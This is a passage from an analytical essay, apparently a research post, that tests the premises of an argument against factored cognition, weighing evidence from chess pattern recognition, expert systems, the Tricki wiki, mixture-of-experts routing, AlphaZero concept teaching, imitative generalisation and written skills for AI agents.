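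The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained can't report its steps either, but it learned from billions of separate estimates by Stockfish rather than from a single long career. Many computers could have shared the work of producing those estimates, and training then combined the results in one set of weights. This is a counterexample to the claim about separate learners, at least for machines.

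Some experts can also report more when other people help them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. One of the researchers and a colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and created a training programme for new nurses. The programme probably didn't pass on everything the experienced nurses knew, but it showed that they could teach more than they could explain at first.

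The conjecture is harder to assess. Suppose a mathematician looks at the sum from Schoenfeld's study,

$$\frac{1}{2!}+\frac{2}{3!}+\cdots+\frac{n}{(n+1)!},$$

and immediately feels that it must equal $1-1/(n+1)!$. Two minutes later, they notice that each term $k/(k+1)!$ is the same as $1/k!-1/(k+1)!$. When they add these differences, everything cancels except the first 1 and the final $1/(n+1)!$. One worker could check the rewritten term and another the cancellation, and neither would need to share the original feeling.

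The proof doesn't explain where that feeling came from, though, so being able to divide the proof doesn't show that a team could have made the guess. Kahneman and Klein discuss a much simpler kind of creative intuition, in which people look for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find it quickly, and to those who do, the answer may seem to come from nowhere. But three workers could each list words that go with one clue, and a fourth could look for a word on all three lists and find "sky". They would all need to know English, but nobody making a list would need to see the other two clues. Mathematicians' guesses would be divisible in the same way if each part of a problem suggested the answer, or something close to it, to a worker who saw only that part.

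## Whether separate workers can match a pattern that spans the whole problem

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain works, gives a reason to believe the recognition argument's second premise, that recognition requires comparing the whole situation with the whole library. He compares a person's understanding to a meeting. Many small specialists in the brain attend the whole meeting, mostly in silence, and each speaks up when a cue it knows appears. In chess, one specialist might suggest protecting the queen in a certain kind of position, and another might suggest moving a pawn. Once the player imagines the pawn move, other specialists may recognise something in the resulting position.

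The specialists also catch exceptions. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other specialists watch for file paths and system libraries, where the rule may fail. Byrnes argues that in factored cognition, a worker hands in a report and leaves, so nobody notices if a cue that the worker would have recognised comes up later. Rafael Harth agreed that this was a problem but said it might be solvable.

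Byrnes has seen something similar in engineering teams. He grants that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of what the others are doing. He thinks 100 people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely. At his last job he worked on algorithms, laser specifications, programmable chips and user requirements for one project, though he was not the best person at each. He worked on all four because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once someone realised that the users needed something else.

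If a laser gives noisy readings, a worker who knows only lasers will look for a better laser, while someone who also knows the software may see that averaging more readings would be enough. This is one engineer's experience, not an experiment, but the difficulty is real. Whoever splits the project has to assign the noise problem to a specialty before anyone knows whether the solution is in the laser or the software.

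### A chess position cut in half

A small chess example shows what can be lost when a problem is split among workers. White has a king on g1, a queen on d1, a rook on f1 and pawns on a2, b2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on h4, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, b6, c7, g7 and h7. Material is level and it is White's turn.

White wins a rook by moving the queen to d5. The queen checks the king on g8 along one diagonal, through e6 and f7, and attacks the rook on a8 along another. Black can't block the check, so the king must move, and White takes the rook.

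Now suppose one worker sees only the left half of the board, files a to d, and another sees only the right half. The left-hand worker can see that the queen would attack an undefended rook from d5. But it seems Black can easily answer by moving the c-pawn to c6, which blocks the diagonal and attacks the queen. This worker can't know that Black will be in check and won't have time for that move. The right-hand worker can see that Black's king has lost the pawn in front of it on the f-file and is open to a diagonal check, but sees no white piece that could give one. If each has to report the best move in their half, neither will mention the queen's move to d5.

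Players remember many chunks by their location on the board, so the right-hand worker could still recognise the castled king in its usual corner. The winning idea is harder to divide because it depends on how the two halves relate.

A summary of the whole board might not help either. "Material is level, Black's queen is close to White's king, and Black's king is slightly exposed" is accurate but leaves out the rook. If the rook were on b8 instead of a8, the same summary would still be accurate, but the queen's move would win nothing. The person writing the summary would already have to suspect the combination to know that the rook's exact square should be included.

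The two workers could succeed if they reported more. The worker with the left half could list what the queen would attack from each of the 13 squares it can reach there. The other worker could list the lines along which Black's king can be checked. A third worker who compared the lists would find that d5 attacks the rook and lies on one of those lines. So the work can be divided even here, but the workers have to pass on facts that look unimportant in their own half.

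### How long an answer can be

Harth proposes, as a general principle for dividing problems, that a good subproblem has a short solution, where the solution includes everything about the subproblem that matters for the larger problem. He uses this to distinguish solving a subproblem from thinking about a problem for an hour, which also produces new knowledge. Someone who studies a chess position for an hour may come away with dozens of ideas that no brief note could convey, while someone who investigates a single bishop move may only need to report that it is terrible.

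He compares this to writing a program of 900,000 lines. If three teams write 300,000 lines each and the parts interact only through simple, well-defined interfaces, each team can ignore almost everything the others do. If the parts interact in many ways, every team has to understand the other two teams' code. Byrnes's engineers were in the second situation, because a decision about the laser could change what the algorithm had to do.

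A commenter offered a counterexample based on XOR, an operation that compares two strings of zeros and ones and writes a 1 wherever they differ. For example, the XOR of 1100 and 1010 is 0110. Suppose the task is to compute two very long strings, f(a) and f(b), and then take their XOR. A natural division is for one worker to compute f(a), another to compute f(b), and a third to take the XOR. The answers to the subproblems are very long, but combining them is trivial.

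Harth replied that the final answer is just as long, and that one worker could instead produce its first half and another its second half, so that each worker's answer would be half as long. He acknowledged that whether this makes the subproblems harder depends on f. If computing half of f(a) requires computing all of it, both workers must do the whole job, which doubles the total work.

The commenter suggested judging a division by the total work it requires, including writing out the subproblems and any work that several people repeat. This seems to be the better test. In the chess example, the list of 13 squares is much longer than the name of a move, but comparing it with the other list takes almost no effort. Short answers are valuable mainly because long ones are usually hard to combine, and a worker with ten minutes has little time to combine them.

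### Showing the whole position to every specialist

The half-board workers failed because each saw only half of the position. A chess position is short enough to show to every worker, so one could instead divide the library of patterns and give each worker a single one. One worker would check whether a queen can move to a square where it attacks both the king and an undefended piece. That worker would find the move to d5 without knowing any other pattern.

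Computer scientists had the idea of dividing pattern recognition among simple workers long before language models. Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, a 1959 design, uses many simple units called demons. Some look for features such as a line or a curve. Other demons each represent one possible answer, such as a letter of the alphabet, and "shout" louder the better the features match it. A final demon picks the answer with the loudest shout.

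Blackboard systems add a shared record of the work so far. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. Its specialist modules monitored a common data structure, the blackboard, and added partial solutions when they could, while a control mechanism decided which module to run next. A module could therefore respond to what another had just written. This is close to Byrnes's meeting, and it shows that people can build a system in which specialists keep responding to one another's work.

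If there are 50,000 patterns, the usual figure, and a language model needs 200 tokens (words or parts of words) to read a position, one pattern and its instructions, then consulting every specialist takes 10 million tokens per position. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that costs one dollar. A search like Leela's, with 400 simulations, would cost about $400 per move.

If each worker is a person who needs ten seconds, one position takes 139 hours of work. Ought's tree of just over a million people, working 15 minutes each, could process about 1,800 positions. This would be an absurd way for people to play chess, but it is possible, and it may be practical for machines.

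It is also wasteful, because almost all the workers will have nothing to report. The discrimination net in chunking theory avoids this by sorting. Each of its 16 or so tests may concern only one square, so 16 people could do them in turn, each passing the question to whoever has the next test. If they started from seven different pieces on the board, they would need 112 tests, or about 19 minutes at ten seconds each. A wrong answer early would send them to the wrong pattern, and relations such as a queen attacking two pieces would need more complicated tests. Still, this kind of recognition can be divided very well among workers once someone has built the net.

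### Where this reply fails

Showing a 200-page proof of about 100,000 tokens to 50,000 specialists takes 5 billion tokens, and a person with ten minutes could not read it. Cutting the proof into 100 pieces would make each piece readable, but a specialist who saw only one piece could not see a connection between page 3 and page 150. Each specialist would have to read about 100 times as much text as the whole proof to cover every pair of pieces, and almost 5,000 times as much to cover every set of three. People avoid this by guessing which pages belong together, but guessing also requires recognition.

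Cues that appear midway also add work, since the specialists must look again whenever the situation changes. They don't need to remember earlier rounds if the blackboard records them. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest against a system that consults each worker only once. In HCH, a worker could ask new subworkers after every development, but would have to include the development in the question, so a half-formed thought that nobody writes down couldn't prompt anyone else.

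Salemi and colleagues tested a modern blackboard system on questions that require finding the right files in a large collection. Each helper was a language model that had studied some of the files. In one version, a main agent assigned tasks to particular helpers. In the other, it posted a request, and helpers replied if they judged that they could contribute. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second version scored 28.5% on average, compared with 24.0% for the first, and cost about 1.8 times as much. On astronomy questions, where the collection contained 1,556 files, it scored 18.0%, compared with 8.5%.

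In one case, three of the eight helpers replied, and together they identified all the files needed, which were spread across their separate collections. This supports the idea that a specialist can often recognise a relevant request more easily than a coordinator can know whom to ask. But every helper was a general language model with its own broad library of patterns, so the experiment divided the files but not the patterns. The researchers also kept the helpers from seeing one another's replies so that they would not influence each other. As a result, one helper's answer could prompt another only if the main agent posted a new request.

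*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system more like the meeting. Its agents communicate only through the blackboard, and a control unit chooses which agent acts next based on what is already written there. A separate agent looks for contradictions between the messages.

The remaining difficulty is choosing among many simultaneous answers. If just 1% of 50,000 specialists wrongly think their pattern applies, they produce 500 false alarms. At ten words each, these would take about 20 minutes to read, twice as long as a worker has in Shah's version of the tree. The readers could compare answers two at a time and discard the weaker one, but this might eliminate an observation that matters only in combination with another. The exposed king in the chess example would probably be discarded this way. Checking every pair of the 500 answers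 instead would take 124,750 comparisons.

Pandemonium picks the loudest demon, which works only if loudness means the same thing for every demon. Language models do not reliably meet this condition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when agents bid for a task by stating their confidence, they often overestimate their abilities. It recommends also considering how often each agent has succeeded at similar tasks. That would help with common patterns, but agents may have no track record with a rare one.

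### Networks that divide their library

Some large language models divide their stored knowledge and also learn which parts to consult. They are mixture-of-experts networks. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. In an ordinary network, all of a layer's weights act on every token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small subnetworks, which engineers call "experts", and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

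$$y=\sum_{i\in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where x is the token's list of numbers, T is the set of chosen subnetworks, $E_i(x)$ is the output of subnetwork i, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 48 layers, each layer has 128 subnetworks and the router chooses eight.

Developers normally train the router and the subnetworks together. As a subnetwork gets better at handling certain tokens, the router learns to send it more of them. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains that without further measures, a few subnetworks would receive most of the tokens and the rest would learn little. Developers therefore usually penalise uneven use during training.

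This arrangement counts against part of the second premise, because the router sends each token to only some of the 128 subnetworks, so no token is matched against the whole library. But each chosen subnetwork receives the token's entire list of numbers, to which the network's attention mechanism has already added information from earlier parts of the text. Dividing the stored knowledge this way is closer to showing every specialist the full chessboard than to cutting the board in half.

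Researchers disagree about what the subnetworks specialise in. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites evidence that the router's choices match human subject areas only weakly. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that the subnetworks specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a system for typesetting mathematics), rather than in broad subjects or individual words.

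Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, split the output of each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B into about a million features, then measured how much each subnetwork contributed to each feature. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51% of a feature's activation on average, although the router's top weight was only 23%. They found separate subnetworks for Java programming, web pages, geometry, and arithmetic with polynomials. Eighty-seven percent of the features sampled from the Java subnetwork concerned Java, compared with 2% in a sample from the others. But another subnetwork handled both algorithms and physical fitness.

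Lasy and colleagues think that such mixtures are normal. For each subnetwork in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into 11 groups on average. A subnetwork with a single topic would have had one group, and 20 features picked at random would have formed about 17. They suggest that unrelated topics can share a subnetwork with little interference because they rarely come up together. These results may be compatible with those of Zhuo and colleagues, because the two studies used different models and Zhuo and colleagues measured what a subnetwork contributes rather than what gets it chosen.

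A human coordinator would struggle to use a library arranged like this, since nothing about a question on algorithms suggests asking the fitness specialist. The router can use it because it learned the arrangement while the arrangement was forming. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found that standard mixture-of-experts models don't separate neatly by subject either. When they kept only the quarter of the subnetworks most relevant to a subject, performance on that subject fell by more than 10 percentage points.

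They then trained a model in which all the tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of subnetworks. It performed about as well as a standard model overall, and lost only about one point when they kept a quarter of its subnetworks. Its groups of subnetworks specialised in subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's specialised in word types such as prepositions and definite articles. The standard model did not withstand the same cut as well, even when they chose which subnetworks to keep more cleverly after training. How well a library can be divided therefore depends partly on how the network learned it.

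Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, went further and trained the subnetworks separately, on different collections of text. When they trained each one on its own, the subnetworks became too different to work together. They solved this by training each alongside the same frozen public model, which served as a common reference point. The combined model scored 41% higher than the public model on average and beat a standard mixture-of-experts model that used the same amount of computation.

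Choosing between the subnetworks was still a problem, because each had learned when to take over from the public model but not from the other subnetworks. Shi and colleagues therefore lowered each subnetwork's score, so that it had to beat the public model by a margin. This is the same problem as choosing the loudest demon, and using the public model as a common reference point made it manageable. Workers in a tree like HCH might use a similar method, for example by rating their answers against the same set of solved problems. But they would have to do it in words, while the subnetworks pass on long lists of numbers that no person has to write or read.

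## Whether a pattern library can be written down for others

The recognition argument's third premise is that no one can write down an expert's library in a form that a worker without it could use in a short context. This matters when workers can communicate only in words. The premise could be true because a written version would lose what makes the library useful, or because the library is too large, which is easier to check.

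### How much space the patterns take

Take the usual estimate of 50,000 chunks and suppose that each contains five pieces. A piece is one of 12 kinds (six types in two colours) on one of 64 squares. The whole list then takes

$$50{,}000\times 5\times\log_2(12\times 64)\approx 2.4\text{ million bits},$$

or about 300 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. This is a back-of-the-envelope estimate, not a published measurement, and it is no more certain than the number of chunks. But even 100,000 chunks would take only 600 kilobytes.

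If the name and square of each piece take two to four tokens, the list comes to between 500,000 and a million tokens. Some current models accept about a million tokens, so the list might just fit in a single context.

A list of arrangements contains none of the moves, plans and judgements that the patterns bring to mind. Adding 50 words of advice to each of the 50,000 chunks would make 2.5 million words, or about 25 long books. Any laptop could store that, but it would no longer fit in a million-token context. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 167 hours to read it all, and a worker with ten minutes would get through only 50 entries. Someone would therefore have to choose the right entries for each worker.

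Fifty words per chunk may also be far too few. At two bytes each, the 270 million parameters of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network take up 540 megabytes, about 1,800 times as much as the bare list of chunks. Networks don't store knowledge as compactly as they could, so this is a poor measure of what a chess player needs to know. Still, so large a gap suggests that most of the knowledge concerns what the patterns are worth rather than what they look like.

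### What an entry has to contain

One of the most common patterns in chess is a white king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. The pawns protect the king but also trap it, so a black rook or queen that reaches the first rank may give checkmate. The standard remedy is to move the h-pawn to h3, which gives the king an escape square.

A worker can easily spot this pattern by checking four squares, but judging whether it matters is harder because it appears in a large share of all games and is usually harmless. A useful entry would need to include an instruction to look for a black rook or queen that can reach the first rank. It would also need a warning that h3 can be a mistake, because it gives Black's g-pawn a target to advance against and may encourage Black to sacrifice a bishop for the pawn. Each of these points refers to another pattern, so a worker who receives only this entry may lack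 the patterns needed to apply it.

Even a very large pattern library can lack the exceptions it needs. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied chess puzzles where a Leela network found the right move and then rejected it. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 57% of these puzzles, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved. Avoiding sacrifices is usually sensible, but the network seems to have learned to avoid them too often.

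In 97% of a larger set of 8,648 such positions, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it preferred. Comparing the positions one move later would therefore have exposed almost all of the mistakes. This is encouraging for a tree of workers, because if one worker can apply a piece of advice and others can check where it leads, the library doesn't have to list every exception in advance. But the check is only as good as the judgement of the resulting positions, and in this case that judgement came from the network's own library.

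### Rules taken from experts

The first large attempt to write down expert knowledge was the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied if-then rules to specialist problems. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, turned the answers into rules and ran the program on test cases. When the program got one wrong, the engineer went back to the expert to find out which rule was missing or mistaken.

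MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on serious infections, had about 500 such rules. One rule was that a round bacterium that grows in chains and is Gram-positive on a standard staining test is probably a streptococcus. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight outside specialists to rate treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them which came from the program. The specialists rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, and no member of the Stanford faculty in the comparison scored higher.

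MYCIN is a counterexample to the third premise, at least within its narrow field. The program had no medical knowledge apart from its rules, and a subworker who had never studied medicine could have applied any one of them. However, a doctor or a laboratory had to supply the facts, and the rules did not cover how to recognise, for example, round cells in chains under a microscope.

The difficulty was getting the rules from the experts. Edward Feigenbaum, who had developed EPAM with Herbert Simon and later led much of the early work on expert systems, called this the bottleneck in building them. Experts had little time, often couldn't say what they were doing, and kept qualifying what they had said. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck describe experts who agree with a textbook rule but add that, after enough cases, one sees that it isn't true. The knowledge then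 threatens to break up into ten thousand special cases.

If finding and testing one rule took an hour, 50,000 rules would take 25 years of full-time interviews. That is a lot of work for one knowledge engineer but not for a large organisation, and a library needs to be written only once. Asking better questions also helps. Researchers who studied neonatal nurses learned useful cues by asking them about specific incidents. Dreyfus and Dreyfus would reply that more interviews only produce more of the rules that experts no longer follow. MYCIN's results suggest that such rules can still be good enough, but MYCIN had 500 rules for one branch of medicine, so its results are weak evidence about a library of 50,000.

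### The Tricki

Some mathematicians tried to write down their own pattern library without an interviewer. In 2009, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and others launched the Tricki, a wiki of methods for solving mathematical problems. Carr (2009), in *Feeling Tricki?*, compared it to a Wikipedia for mathematical strategies, tactics and techniques. Its advice ranged from very general, such as inventing an easier problem when the original is too hard, to very specific.

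One specific technique was to use the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a combination of waves, to turn a linear differential equation into a polynomial one. Suppose we know the function f and want to find u, where

$$u''-u=f.$$

The transform replaces each derivative with multiplication by iω, where ω is the frequency of a wave and i is the square root of −1. If $\hat u$ and $\hat f$ are the transforms of u and f, the equation becomes

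$$-(\omega^2+1)\,\hat u=\hat f.$$

We can now find $\hat u$ by dividing, and then reverse the transform to get u.

The equation $u''-x^2u=f$ is also linear and looks only slightly different. But the transform turns multiplication by $x^2$ into a second derivative, so we get

$$\hat u''-\omega^2\hat u=\hat f,$$

which has the same form as the equation we started with. Someone with only a one-sentence version of the technique could do all this work and make no progress. A longer article could explain that the method works best when the coefficients are constants, and a worker could check for that quickly. Here the exception is easy to write down once someone has thought of it.

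The Tricki never became the comprehensive library that its founders hoped for. *Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014) still described it as "intended to develop" into a large store of techniques, five years after its launch. Only a copy from August 2020 remains online. According to a notice on its front page, active development has ended, but the site still has "a number of excellent articles". The notice also recommends MathOverflow, where mathematicians answer each other's research questions.

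MathOverflow probably succeeded partly because contributing to it is easier than contributing to the Tricki. To write a good Tricki article, a mathematician had to choose a technique, think of problems it might help with, and explain it to readers whose backgrounds they didn't know. On MathOverflow, a reader supplies the problem, and any mathematician who recognises it can reply with only the knowledge that applies.

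This also solves a problem for readers. Many of Schoenfeld's students knew the methods they needed but didn't think of them, and a store of techniques doesn't help much if readers don't know which one to look up. The Tricki offered several ways to find an article, but readers still had to describe their problem well enough to choose one. On MathOverflow, experts match the problem to a technique. That makes it a much better tool for mathematicians, but weaker evidence that a written library can replace experts. The Tricki's failure isn't strong evidence for the third premise either, because nobody finished writing it.

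### Teaching AlphaZero's patterns to grandmasters

Researchers can look for human chess concepts in a chess network's internal numbers. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many of these concepts could be predicted accurately from the program's internal numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for concepts such as control of the centre in a 270-million-parameter network. They could identify these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers that account for its superior play. If the deeper layers use concepts that have no human names, a written library would have to convey them in some other way.

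Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to do this with examples. They first looked for concepts that might explain AlphaZero's plans. For a given position, they took the line of play that its search preferred and a worse line from the same search tree. The network represents each position along these lines as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for a second list, v, that satisfies

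$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's numbers after t moves of the better and the worse line. The condition requires whatever v measures to be at least as strong in the better line as in the worse one at each step. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, makes most of them zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

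This produced many candidates, most of them useless or specific to one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions involving a candidate concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Only 2.4% of the candidates passed. The researchers then removed 27% of those because AlphaZero's games did not explain them consistently better than human games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

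Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one named or described the concepts to them at any stage.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
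|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small if it is meant to reflect the variation among the 13 concepts. The average implies a total gain of 11 puzzles, and any whole-number changes that fit this total and the pattern of rises and falls give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors, so it is probably real but much less certain than the published figure suggests.

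The experiment also had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the puzzles called for strange moves, and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think top players are less susceptible because they already look for unobvious ideas.

One of the puzzles shows why the concepts are hard to put into words. A grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. With the pawn on h6, White can later sacrifice the queen and get the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. "Provoke a weakness before you develop" accurately describes this, but chess players already know that idea. It is harder to recognise, many moves before it matters, that this particular weakness is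 worth provoking.

The results therefore count against a strict version of the third premise. A few positions with their solutions take up very little text, and they seem to have taught the grandmasters something that neither they nor the researchers could fully describe. But the four grandmasters were among the best chess players in the world, and they could probably understand the examples only because of the patterns they already knew. The experiment shows that written examples can extend an existing pattern library, but the premise is about workers who don't have one.

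### Searching for notes that help people predict

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts one at a time. Paul Christiano has proposed "learning the prior", a way to search for a complete set of notes. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version. The aim is to let people use what a model could learn from a dataset that is too large or too complicated for them to study themselves.

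In Barnes's example, people have to identify dog breeds that they don't know. They have a set of labelled photos, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and a set of new photos without labels, in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean "husky". Imitative generalisation tries to avoid this as follows:

1. A search procedure proposes a set of notes, such as "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf."
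2. People judge how plausible the notes are, before looking at the labelled photos.
3. People use the notes to guess the labels of those photos, and the procedure records how much probability they gave to the correct ones.
4. The procedure keeps changing the notes to improve the combined score for plausibility and prediction.
5. People use the best notes to label the new photos, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

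The search would need far too many human judgements, so models learn to predict what people would answer in the second and third steps. If D is the set of labelled photos, x a photo, y its label and z the notes, the search looks for

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big],$$

where $P_H$ is the probability that a person would assign. The first term is plausibility and the second is success at prediction.

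The rule about snow and the rule about wolf-like dogs predict the labelled photos equally well, so the choice between them depends on plausibility. The snow rule is less plausible because people know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the weather. But enough evidence can outweigh plausibility. Suppose people consider one set of notes a thousand times less plausible than another, but the less plausible set makes them twice as confident in the correct label of each photo. After ten photos, it has the higher score, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

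The same method could in principle test the third premise in chess. Chess positions would replace the photos, the labels would be Stockfish's estimates of who is winning, and the notes would have to help ordinary people predict those estimates. If a thorough search found no notes that let people do this well, the premise would look strong. Any notes that worked would be a written pattern library for people who never acquired one through experience.

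No one knows how to carry out such a search, and Barnes describes the method as a research proposal rather than an algorithm. Training a network adjusts each of its numbers slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. A text can't be adjusted this gradually, so improving a long one is much harder. Barnes suggests that people could propose changes and a model could learn to imitate their proposals.

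The notes might also be too long for anyone to read. The proposal then relies on factored cognition itself, since Barnes hopes that a system like amplification could find the relevant parts. For the imaginary chess library, 1,000 workers could each read 2,500 words in ten minutes and report anything that applied to the current position. An index would greatly reduce this work if the workers could tell which headings to look under.

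Barnes considers the limits of language the biggest problem with written notes. Dog breeds are probably much easier to teach with pictures than with descriptions, and a worker who checks for described features one by one may never match someone who recognises the dog at a glance. A complete description of what a vision network knows about images would be extremely long. People can at least use their good eyesight to recognise dogs, but they have no similar advantage with notes about how proteins fold.

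The notes could instead be a neural network with labelled parts. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to identify dogs. Written instructions would have to explain how to find edges and shapes in a grid of pixels. The task would be much easier if the person could use parts of a network labelled "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat", and nobody would have to explain how those parts worked. But a label might be wrong, since a snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the original photos. To catch the error, people would have to notice that the detector did not respond to ears, tail or coat.

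With such a network, the workers would have a library without learning or reading it, and would only need to understand its outputs. This avoids the third premise more than it refutes it, because most of the patterns would remain in the network's weights.

### Written libraries for AI agents

Developers of AI agents already use written libraries, though produced by simpler methods. An agent may keep notes on problems it has solved or have access to "skills", which are folders of instructions and sometimes code. It typically sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when the skill seems relevant.

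*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun et al., 2025) let language models carry notes from one problem to the next without changing their weights. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% after it wrote down a short program that solved the puzzles and began to reuse it. This is almost an ideal case for a written library, because one entry covers every puzzle and it is obvious when to use it. On a set of difficult science questions, where no single method works for everything, notes improved another model's score by only about nine points.

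Notes can also get worse as an agent revises them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and whose accuracy had reached 66.7%. The model then rewrote the notes as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes. Zhang and colleagues got better results by adding and editing separate entries instead of rewriting everything. This fits Feigenbaum's experience, since the useful part of the notes seems to have been in the details that a summary leaves out.

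Li and colleagues compared skills from different sources in *SkillsBench* (2026). Skills that people had prepared raised agents' task completion rate by about 16 percentage points on average. The gain was about 52 points in healthcare but less than five in software engineering, perhaps because the models had already learned much more about software in training. The skills made agents less successful on 16 of 84 tasks. Short, focused skills worked better than comprehensive documentation.

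When the models had to write their own skills before attempting a task, they gained nothing on average. The models in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* did benefit from their own notes, which they wrote after working on similar problems. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that the notes were useful when they recorded something the model had learned by trying.

All of these agents could use their training to fill in much of what a brief instruction left out. For example, a healthcare skill might include an instruction to convert every measurement to the same unit, but not explain what a unit is or how to write the code. The results are therefore good evidence that text can supply specialist knowledge to workers who already have a broad general library, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for workers who must learn everything from the text.

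## Putting the pattern library into every worker by training

The agents that used written skills could make sense of a short instruction because training had already taught them a great deal. This suggests the most direct reply to the recognition argument. A worker with a short context can still have a very large library, because the library is in the model's weights, which every copy shares. Training each of the 1,010,101 people in Ought's tree to become a chess master, at 10,000 hours each, would take about 10 billion hours of practice. A model needs to be trained only once, however many copies are made, and copying Ruoss and colleagues' 540-megabyte chess network takes seconds.

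The fourth premise, that a learner can acquire the library only through its own long experience, is therefore false for copies. It is also doubtful for a second model that learns from the first. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a strong model's performance by training a weaker one to imitate its outputs. If the strong model learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success, imitation costs far less than the original training. The second model still needs many examples, but it doesn't have to repeat the first one's failed attempts.

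But some learner must first have had the experience, and Rafael Harth's objection applies to that step. Harth argues that factored cognition can't divide a person's primitives, the hidden operations in their cognitive library, so it can only use the primitives its workers already have or help them create new ones.

Under the first option, every worker in the tree starts with a professor's library. But the tree then fails on any problem that needs patterns no professor has, unless explicit reasoning can replace them. Under the second option, workers have too little time to learn many patterns. At chunking theory's rate of 8 seconds per chunk, a worker could learn at most 75 chunks in ten minutes and would lose them all when the turn ended. Harth grants that workers would form some new primitives during a run, since all learning probably involves this, but he claims they can't form the ones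 that one person could develop by thinking for a very long time.

This seems right about HCH, but amplification and distillation avoid the problem if training can turn the tree's slow answers into patterns that later workers recognise immediately.

### How training could add new patterns

A model that can't give $2^{10}$ from memory could have copies of itself do the nine doublings and then train on the result. Afterwards it would answer 1024 at once, and Harth would count this as a new primitive. No copy would need long experience, because training would collect the results of many short pieces of work.

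A useful pattern has to work on new problems, which is harder than memorising one answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describe a success by Deng and colleagues, who trained models on worked arithmetic problems and gradually removed the written steps until only a small fraction remained. Balesni and colleagues add that a model can sometimes do parts of an arithmetic problem in parallel, so the result may not carry over to problems where each step depends on the one before.

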